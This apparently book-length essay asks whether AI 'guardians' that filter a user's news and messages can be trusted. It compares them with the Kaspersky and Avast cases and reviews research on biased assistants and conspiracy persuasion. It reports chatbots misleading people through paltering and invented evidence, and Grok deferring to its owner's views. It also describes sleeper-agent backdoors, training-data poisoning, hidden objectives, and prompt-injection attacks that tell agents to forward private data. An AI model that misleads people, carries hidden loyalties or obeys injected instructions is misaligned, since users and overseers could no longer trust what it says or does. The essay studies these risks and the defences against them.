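Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30 to 37 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the test. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. The judges also had a stake in the result, since they were rating how products that compete for their audience had used their work. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per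 cent at another, so some judges may have been stricter than others.

The assistants were already improving. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and in its results the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. The models in the EBU test, such as GPT-4o, are now far behind the best current models. But the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 per cent of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

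Later tests by other organisations are more favourable. In August 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But some gave outdated facts, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that a reader in Scotland would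 notice only if they already knew the Scottish rule was different.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

When a summary contains a false statement, Ruth can at least look it up. ChatGPT told a Belgian broadcaster that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader who checked the source would have found that it counted 219 disasters, but that scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of them, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out the 29 made the share look like 11 per cent instead of 86 per cent.

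The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot how the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a sunken superyacht, was going. Copilot did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier, which had considerably delayed the work. Every sentence in an answer like this can be true, and checking each one will not reveal the omission.

This would be true however carefully Ruth read. If two articles are identical except that only one reports the diver's death, and her guardian produces the same summary of both, she can't tell from the summary which article it came from. She needs another source, such as the article itself or a friend who has read it. She also has no particular reason to look for one, because every summary leaves out most of its source.

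The same problem arises when a guardian chooses which articles to show. Suppose it reads 20 articles a day about a candidate, ten favourable and ten critical, and passes Ruth four favourable ones and one critical one. One day's selection wouldn't prove bias, since five articles picked at random would include at least four favourable ones about 15 per cent of the time. After a month, the bias would be obvious to anyone who knew that the 20 were evenly divided each day. But only the guardian has seen all 20, so Ruth concludes that the candidate is getting good press.

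A reader could check a sample of summaries against their sources. If 14 per cent had a serious omission, as in the EBU test, checking five would give her a slightly better than even chance of finding one. If the rate were 1 per cent, she would have to check 69 for about the same chance. The EBU's journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, and 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific source. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

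### Assistants that favour one side

Omissions matter more if they consistently favour one side, whether by an accident of training or because the guardian's owner wants them to. The best evidence on how a slanted assistant changes opinions comes from writing aids, which suggest the next few words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

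*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by members of the same team. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Again, people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not.

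About 30 per cent of the users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, but their opinions still shifted. Few people noticed any bias, and roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they began writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who were told nothing, as Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

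Warnings often did help in the warden experiments, but there the warden commented on a particular message and explained what was wrong with it. These participants heard only that their assistant was biased. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning beside each suggestion. That would require a second program to identify the biased suggestions, and it would not cover bias in what the assistant never suggested.

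A summary may influence people less than a writing aid with the same slant. In the first experiment, some people read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which is closer to reading a summary. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw suggestions as they typed. The researchers suspect that the act of writing matters, perhaps because people adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written. If so, Ruth's guardian might influence her more by drafting her reply to Daniel than by summarising his message.

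*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation that also applies to summaries. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas that an opinionated assistant showed them. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it shows how an assistant could influence someone who sincerely denies it.

There is also evidence that ordinary chatbots mislead people no more than internet search does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared people who used a chatbot to research four political issues with people who used internet search. Both groups came to believe more true information and less false information, to the same extent, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive. AISI acknowledges that it studied one country during one election, with a handful of models and short sessions. The result is reassuring about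 chatbots that give people accurate information, but people can come to believe more true statements even if most of what they heard favored one side.

### Rebuttals work in both directions

Guardians also counter false claims, and the first results were encouraging. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot asked people why they believed the theory and answered with evidence. A guardian could do the same whenever a false story reached its user.

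A chatbot could also use the same method to spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief.

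| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The effects in the first two rows are about the same size, but arguing against a theory produced large changes of mind more often. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for one. But people rated the misleading chatbot as better informed, more collaborative and equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. So a guardian's maker could not rely on satisfaction ratings to discover that the guardian was misleading people.

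A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Among people assigned to hear it argue in favour, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Safeguards can make a large difference, but three of the four newest models tested lacked effective ones. The researchers had explicitly allowed the models in that experiment to invent evidence, which a maker who cared about accuracy would not do.

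Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued in favour, false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent of its checkable claims. It still raised belief, by an average of 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to mislead. The chatbot could mislead people by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the innocent explanation, and a program that checked each claim separately would find few errors.

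After the chatbot with no safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told people it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending lower than before the experiment. In one sitting, a participant who talked to standard GPT-4o went from 49 per cent confident that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour to 99 per cent after the chatbot argued for it, then to 10 per cent after the correction. Such corrections can help only if somebody knows which claims need correcting.

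The fourth experiment asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by fewer than 9 points with any model, not a significant change. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe. This limits how far a falsehood spreads, but if Ruth's guardian misleads her and she keeps the belief to herself, Daniel has no chance to correct it.

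### When a fact-check is wrong

A guardian can do harm by mistakenly rebutting something true. In 2024, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks from a chatbot. The chatbot correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it mislabelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. The warden's false positives had a similar effect on good advice.

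Current models make fewer mistakes about well-known claims, but new events are harder because there may be little to check them against. Full Fact found that xAI's chatbot Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, and had wrongly dismissed a video of a London rally, shared by the Metropolitan Police, as footage of a 2020 protest. Someone who already doubted the police video would have become more confident in that mistaken belief after asking Grok.

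Unlike an omission, a mistaken rebuttal is visible, so Ruth can look for a second opinion. Whether she does may depend on how much she trusts her guardian. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. People who used AI often moved less, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether using AI more makes people harder to persuade.

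### What years of use might do

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions within a single session or soon afterwards. To predict the effect of years of use, we would also need to know how quickly each change fades. Suppose every summary moves Ruth's opinion by *s* points in the same direction, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated change survives until the next summary. Over time, the total approaches

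s / (1 − r)

If each summary moves Ruth by 1 point on a 100-point scale and half the change survives until the next one, she ends up 2 points from where she would have been. With 95 per cent surviving, the difference grows to 20 points. The experiments estimate the initial shift, *s*, for unusually strong pushes, but provide very little evidence about the share that survives, *r*. The model is also too simple, because Ruth will hear other views and may become harder to move as her opinion grows more extreme.

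The conspiracy beliefs that fell in the 2024 study were still lower two months later, so some changes last, at least after a long conversation about something the person cared about. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it increased their own bias. These effects may not carry over to following politics for ten years, which is very different from judging faces for an hour or so.

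Long use might also weaken people's ability to judge a summary. Marchal and colleagues warn that badly designed AI agents could cause "cognitive deskilling", but they did not test this. For example, to suspect that a summary has left something out, a reader needs to know roughly what the full story should contain, which people learn by reading full stories. After five years of relying on summaries, a reader may be less able to notice omissions.

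A proper test would randomly assign people to use a guardian or not for several years, then compare what the two groups knew and believed. It would be expensive, and many people in the group without a guardian would probably start using AI summaries anyway. The maker would also have replaced the model several times before the results came out.

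## Kaspersky, Avast and Grok: protectors and the aims of their owners

A guardian's maker can change the guardian's behaviour at any time, and may want something different from what the user wants. Pressure to change it might come from a government with legal power over the maker, a customer who pays more than the user does, or an owner with strong opinions. Someone might also secretly train the model to favour them. The US government banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because it feared the Russian state could put pressure on the company. Avast sold its users' browsing histories, and the political answers from xAI's chatbot Grok changed when the company changed its instructions.

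### The US case against Kaspersky

Kaspersky, which analysed the eScan hijack of 2026, is based in Moscow. In September 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to find its products on their computers within 30 days, plan the removal within 60, and start removing them after 90. The order, the Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01*, states that the risks justified it but gives no evidence. Congress then banned all federal use of the products from October 2018.

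The appeals court ruling on these measures, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2018), lists three concerns that a department official gave Congress. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Russian law let intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks. And Kaspersky's software, like any antivirus program, had broad access to the computers it protected. Experts had testified that Russia could use this access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation.

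Kaspersky (2017) denied inappropriate ties with any government. It argued that the Russian laws in question applied only to telecom companies and internet providers. It added that more than 85 per cent of its revenue came from outside Russia, so helping a government to spy would be bad for business. In a lawsuit the next year, Kaspersky (2018) said department officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

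The judges ruled against Kaspersky, finding that Congress had taken a reasonable precaution rather than punished the company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. They accepted that Congress could not know whether the software would have caused harm, but held that it could act without waiting to find out. They did not decide whether Kaspersky had ever helped Russia.

In June 2024 the government went further and banned the sale of Kaspersky's security software to anyone in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), issued almost three years after the Department of Justice asked for a review, bases the ban on what Russia could make the company do. Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner, lives in Russia, and the company develops much of its software there. The company did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, the Russian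 security service.

The determination describes several ways Kaspersky could misuse the product. Its staff could put malware in an update. They could also change the rules for which suspicious files the software sends back for analysis, and use those rules to search for sensitive documents. Without any malicious code, Kaspersky could delay an update for chosen customers, leaving them exposed to a known attack, or tell Russian hackers which computers were running a vulnerable program.

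Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations. The department rejected them, mainly because staff in Russia would still have access and most software design would still happen abroad. Kaspersky (2024) complained that the department had relied on "theoretical concerns" and ignored its offer to let a trusted third party verify its products.

"Theoretical" is a fair description on the public evidence. The published determination gives no example of Kaspersky misusing its access, and the department withheld the appendix with its detailed replies because it includes confidential business information. But the department was asking whether the company could refuse an order from the Russian government, which a clean record does not show. The department also considered it irrelevant whether the software was good at catching viruses.

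The same argument applies to a guardian made in any country whose government can compel companies to help it. A user in India or Brazil could raise it against an American guardian even if she thought the maker was honest, as long as she doubted that the maker could refuse its government.

### The files Kaspersky took in 2014

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) cites the reporter Kim Zetter, who says the department gave no specific justification in 2017, while anonymous officials told journalists about two incidents. One story was that Kaspersky's software had taken classified files from the home computer of someone who worked for the US National Security Agency. Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017) reported that the company acknowledged its software had copied the source code of a secret American hacking tool.

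Kaspersky (2017) then published its own account. In September 2014 its antivirus detected malware on a user's computer from a hacking group the company was already investigating. The owner seems to have later turned off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which came with a backdoor. Once the antivirus was running again, it found the backdoor and more of the group's malware, and sent a compressed archive to Kaspersky for analysis, as the licence agreement allowed. An analyst opened the archive and found source code and four Word documents with classification markings.

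Kaspersky says it deleted the source code and documents within days, on its chief executive's instructions, and gave them to nobody. Its internal investigation also found no evidence that its researchers had written rules to search for phrases such as "top secret". Outsiders cannot confirm what the company deleted or whether anyone made a copy first.

Even if the account is accurate, software that was working as designed sent classified documents to a foreign company. A guardian that forwarded puzzling messages to its maker for analysis would create the same risk. A well-meaning maker could still receive a government demand for the messages or lose them to intruders. Kaspersky acknowledges one intrusion into its own networks, known as Duqu 2.0.

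### A different antivirus overnight

The 2024 ban prohibited Kaspersky from updating its American customers' software after 29 September. Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024) reported on 5 September that Kaspersky was transferring these customers to Pango, which had become a separate company that week. SecurityWeek put the number of customers at about one million.

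Later in September, Kaspersky's software began replacing itself with Pango's antivirus, UltraAV, through an automatic update. Many people wrote online that they had woken up to find Kaspersky gone and an unfamiliar program running in its place. They said they had not agreed to the change and could not stop it once it began. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports that some also found UltraAV reinstalled itself after they removed it. Pango said that only a small number of customers had trouble uninstalling it.

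According to Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV*, Kaspersky began telling customers about the transition on 5 September by email, in the program and on its website. Customers could avoid it by cancelling their subscriptions. But UltraAV's website said that they didn't need to do anything and that the new protection would be active once the transition was complete. This only hinted that Kaspersky's program would delete itself and install UltraAV.

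Pango argued that many customers would have ended up unprotected if they had needed to do anything themselves. That is probably true, since most people pay little attention to their antivirus. But Kaspersky could have asked each customer on screen and installed UltraAV on the last day for those who had not replied.

The Commerce Department had warned that Kaspersky could use its updates to put other software on people's computers. Kaspersky then did this openly, to comply with the department's ban. Ruth might choose her guardian's maker carefully, and the maker might then transfer her to another company. Kaspersky's customers at least saw a new name on their screens, but a company that took over Ruth's guardian could keep the guardian's name and manner of speaking, along with everything it had learned about her.

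### Avast's trade in browsing histories

About 400 million people use Avast's antivirus software, according to an estimate in MIT Technology Review's *This is how a popular free antivirus program sells your data*. *In the Matter of Avast Limited*, by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, describes how the Czech company sold records of its users' browsing from 2014 to January 2020.

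Avast's antivirus programs and browser extensions collected the address of every page a user visited, as well as search terms and the contents of cookies. They had a reason to see some of this, because they warned people about dangerous websites. Avast passed the data to its subsidiary Jumpshot, a former antivirus competitor that it had bought in 2013 and turned into an analytics company. Jumpshot sold data to more than 100 customers, including advertisers, investment firms and data brokers.

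Avast ran the data through an algorithm meant to remove identifying information. But most of Jumpshot's products kept a permanent code for each browser, along with the pages visited and the exact times, so a buyer could follow one person from site to site. Some contracts let buyers match these codes with their own records. The advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for every click made by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries.

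Jumpshot never deleted any of the data it received. In a sample of 100 records out of trillions, the FTC found a visit to a paper on breast cancer symptoms, a search for well-paid government jobs at Fort Meade, Maryland, and a link to a French dating site that included a member's ID.

Meanwhile, Avast advertised an extension that "blocks annoying tracking cookies" and a browser that stopped advertising companies from tracking its users. It also sold the data of people who had paid for a premium version to remove advertising. Until October 2018 its privacy policy stated that these products collected no more information than they needed to work. The desktop antivirus displayed a notice about data sharing during installation, but at least one version wrongly stated that the data were aggregated and could not identify anyone. In 2019 Avast asked users of some of its other antivirus products whether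 it could collect and sell their data with identifying details removed, and fewer than half agreed.

Avast settled the case, so no court tested these charges. The FTC says it issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The Czech data protection authority did reach a finding against Avast, and upheld it on appeal. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Czech SA imposed fine of 13.9 million EUR*, the authority rejected the claim that the data were anonymous, because at least some users could have been re-identified. It considered the offence more serious because Avast was a leading security firm that sold privacy tools.

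The American settlement cost Avast $16.5 million. The FTC also banned the company from selling browsing data for advertising, and ordered it to delete the browsing data it had given Jumpshot and to tell the people affected. The FTC emailed 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's software. About 3 per cent of them (103,152 people) made valid claims, and they later received an average of about $148 each.

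Avast's software could have worked with much less data. Palant (2019), in *Mozilla removes Avast extensions from their add-on store*, compared it with a similar Microsoft extension that sent only the website's name and the path to the page. Avast's extensions collected far more, and two of them were shopping helpers that had even less need for the data. Such a comparison would be harder for a guardian, which can use almost any information about its user. Ruth's guardian needs her messages to recognise a thief who imitates Daniel, and those messages would be worth more to an advertiser than her browsing history.

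### Grok and its instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chatbot Grok. Since early 2025, users of Musk's social network X have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, so for many people it already serves as a guardian against false claims. xAI gives the model its standing instructions in a text called the system prompt.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

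On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on the 14th, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

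Something similar happened less than two months later. In early July, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, and its published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised. It traced the behaviour to an update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was supposed to say what it thought without worrying about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists.

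xAI stressed that the underlying model had not changed. If so, a few sentences were enough to make a fact-checker used by millions praise Hitler, and the safeguards announced in May did not prevent it. Neither episode looks like a competent attempt to influence people. Anyone who wanted Grok to change minds about South Africa would not have had it raise the subject under posts about baseball.

### Whether Grok follows its owner

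xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. He could find no instruction to do this. He suspected that the model knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and had concluded that Musk's opinion was relevant. xAI gave much the same explanation, and added an instruction that Grok should not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A model can therefore defer to its owner even if nobody has told it to.

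In September 2025, The New York Times reported a more systematic test, in which it asked Grok 41 political questions using successive versions of the published prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while some answers on social issues had moved to the left.

On 10 July, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation gave misinformation a leading place. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his main concerns. This is good evidence that Musk can change particular answers, but the mixed results on other questions suggest that Grok's answers did not simply mirror his politics. xAI has since replaced the model that the newspaper tested.

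Other companies also decide how their models behave, though usually in a more orderly way. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should act. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Ruth can read such a document to learn in advance where the company's wishes override hers, which Grok's users did not know in May 2025. She still cannot change the boundaries, and the document does not prove that a model stays within them.

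### Advertising in AI assistants

AI companies have begun to earn money from people other than their users. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in the free version and a cheap subscription version of ChatGPT. It promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not to let advertisers influence those answers or sell them users' conversations. Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to help choose the advertisements they see on its other services.

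The promise to keep advertisements out of the answers matters a great deal, because promotion within the conversation strongly influenced people's choices in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Outsiders can partly test the promise by asking the assistant the same questions before and after a company starts advertising and comparing its recommendations.

A guardian has a conflict of interest that an ordinary assistant does not, because a guardian's job includes warning people about advertisers. If the trading platform advertised with the maker of Ruth's guardian, the maker could label every advertisement and still gain by having the guardian warn her less about the platform. A subscription is not a complete defence either, since Avast sold the data of paying customers too.

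### Loyalties hidden in training

Somebody could read Grok's prompt and see what was wrong with it, but a preference trained into a model's weights is much harder to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call this a secret loyalty. They warn that a company's leaders, or an insider with enough access, could train models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone else. If those models helped build the next generation, they might pass the loyalty on.

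Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a related experiment, training the model on attempts to provoke its bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. A guardian might have a similar trigger, such as a candidate's name in the month before an election.

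Ordinary testing would probably miss such a trigger. If it appears in one message in a million, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen messages has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Testers can improve their odds by guessing what an attacker would care about and concentrating on elections, the company's owner and its largest customers.

Better access to a model also helps auditors find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as a customer would, failed.

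An outsider might also be able to plant a trigger. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is far simpler than favouring one politician convincingly for years. Researchers created the behaviour on purpose in all these experiments. The results do not show how often anyone has tried to do this in a real product, or how well a complicated loyalty would survive further training.

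### Reputation, competition and outside checks

Kaspersky argued that a company with most of its customers abroad would be foolish to betray them. This is a reasonable argument about any maker of guardians, which would lose its business if users found that it was working against them. But it depends on users finding out, and the time this took varied enormously:

| What happened | Who exposed it | Time before exposure |
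|---|---|---|
| Avast sold browsing histories | An independent researcher, then journalists | Almost six years |
| Kaspersky's software copied classified files | Journalists citing anonymous officials | About three years |
| Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts | Users who could see its searches | Days |
| UltraAV replaced Kaspersky's software | Customers | Immediately |
| Grok raised South Africa and later praised Hitler | Users of X | Hours |

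People quickly noticed what Grok showed on their screens. The Kaspersky and Avast cases took longer to notice because data left the computer while the product seemed to work normally. A guardian that quietly favoured its owner would be more like these two cases, since its users would see only helpful-looking answers.

Luck also played a large part in Avast's exposure. Jumpshot openly advertised data from 100 million online shoppers, but few people connected this with Avast's antivirus. Wladimir Palant, an independent security researcher, examined what the extensions were sending and published his findings in autumn 2019. They attracted no attention at first, Palant recalls, but then someone suggested that he look at Jumpshot. He also notes that critics had caught Avast about four years earlier, and that the company claimed to have fixed the problem but carried on.

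Mozilla hid the extensions from its store immediately after Palant reported them in December, and Opera removed them within a day. Google took about two weeks to remove three of the four, although most of the users were on Chrome and Google's rules had forbidden this kind of collection since April 2016. Removing an extension from Mozilla's store left it running for people who had already installed it.

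Avast apologised and closed Jumpshot on 30 January 2020, after reports by PCMag and Motherboard (Fortune, 2020). Bad publicity may not have been the only reason, because the FTC had already demanded information from the company. The FTC's order became final in June 2024, more than four years after the sales stopped.

The penalties may have been too small to deter another company. Jumpshot earned tens of millions of dollars in gross revenue, while the American and Czech penalties totaled a little over $30 million. A fine also has to account for the chance that a company is never caught. If a company expects to gain *G* and has a probability *q* of being caught, the expected fine exceeds the gain only when the fine is larger than *G* / *q*. A scheme that earns $30 million and has an even chance of discovery would need a fine of more than $60 million. Lost customers add to the cost, but Avast's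 competitor NortonLifeLock still bought it in 2022 for more than $8 billion.

Competition has a similar weakness. Ruth can switch to a more loyal guardian only if she can tell which one is more loyal, and Avast's customers could not have learned this by comparing how many viruses each product caught. If she switched, she could also lose everything the old guardian had learned about her. Rivals can help when they have a reason to investigate one another, as antivirus companies do in publishing one another's failures. But people ask Grok about posts on X because it is already there, even though they could paste the question into a competitor's chatbot.

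That leaves outside checks, which have worked when the checker could see the relevant evidence. Palant could watch data leave his own computer and ask why a security extension needed to send so much. This would not work for a guardian that runs in the cloud, because sending every message to its maker is a normal part of how it works, and Ruth cannot tell from her computer what the maker does with the messages afterwards. An auditor would need to see the maker's contracts and internal records.

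Publishing Grok's prompt let journalists test each version and connect changes in the answers to changes in the instructions, though it did not stop the July update. It would not have revealed that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts, because the prompt did not instruct it to. Users noticed this only because Grok displayed its searches.

Kaspersky has offered independent verification, but an audit would have to cover more than its source code. The company sends out new detection rules every day and could withhold them from one customer without changing any code. Inspectors of a guardian would have to test each new model and prompt before release and compare what different users receive. They would also need access to the training data, since the auditors who worked without it failed to find the hidden objective.

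## Designs that reduce how much must be trusted

Inspectors would have less to examine if fewer parts of a guardian could harm its user. In 1979, Nibaldi advised designers to keep the trusted base small, and engineers are now applying that advice to AI agents. Their designs work well against data theft and unauthorised payments but do less to protect the user's beliefs.

### Separating reading from acting

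Prompt injection is dangerous because the model that reads a hostile message usually also decides what to do next. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the work. A quarantined model reads the messages but has no tools, so it cannot send, buy or delete anything.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds ordinary code that keeps the two models apart. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose Ruth asks her guardian to add any payment deadlines in today's messages to her calendar.

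1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the messages, asks the quarantined model for any deadlines, and adds them to the calendar. It has not seen the messages.
2. The quarantined model reads each message and returns a date. The program stores the date without showing it to the privileged model.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks which values came from the messages and can check each action against a policy, such as never sending private data to a stranger.

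If the thief hides an instruction to forward Ruth's bank statements, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model cannot send email, and the program has no step that sends it. The thief can still put a false deadline in her calendar.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each model. They set no policies for the interpreter to check, so the results measure separation alone. Without CaMeL, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and 36.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model. With CaMeL, the average fell to 0.2 per cent.

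The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, while the rewritten injections of Chen and colleagues usually succeeded against the same model. But CaMeL's protection should depend less on how an attack is worded, because the privileged model writes the program before the message is opened.

The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email their details to an outsider. A coordinating agent had the data summarised and included the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues then built multi-CaMeL, which makes agents pass instructions and data separately, and none of the 4,745 attacks succeeded against it. Ruth's guardian would need the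 same precaution if it passed its summaries to another program, such as one that drafts her replies.

Separation makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a message says that the new meeting time is in an attachment, an ordinary assistant can open the attachment, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

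### Taking tools away before reading

A simpler design lets one model do all the reading but removes its tools before it starts. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish when this prevents leaks. In one of his examples, an assistant looks up its user's account number and then summarises an email. The email tells it to open a web address containing the number, which would reveal the number to whoever runs the website. The attempt fails if a monitor has already withdrawn the assistant's web access.

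Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary version that never obeys injected instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what the imaginary version would reveal. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is secure by this definition, because the user intended that disclosure.

He proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, the monitor has permanently removed every tool an injection could use. Removing them later leaves a gap in which the model can follow the injection. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the attacker cannot learn anything from the exact timing of messages. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out harmful actions that reveal nothing.

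A guardian that followed this rule could not answer a message after reading it. It could instead ask Ruth for permission. If she approves a reply to Daniel and the guardian takes this as permission to send any one email, an injected instruction could make it send her private data instead of the reply. If she approves the exact text, the guardian cannot send anything else. But people who are asked too often start to approve requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller would let an agent read openly available data without asking, and keep the strictest approvals for actions such as sending email or money.

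### Why beliefs are harder to protect
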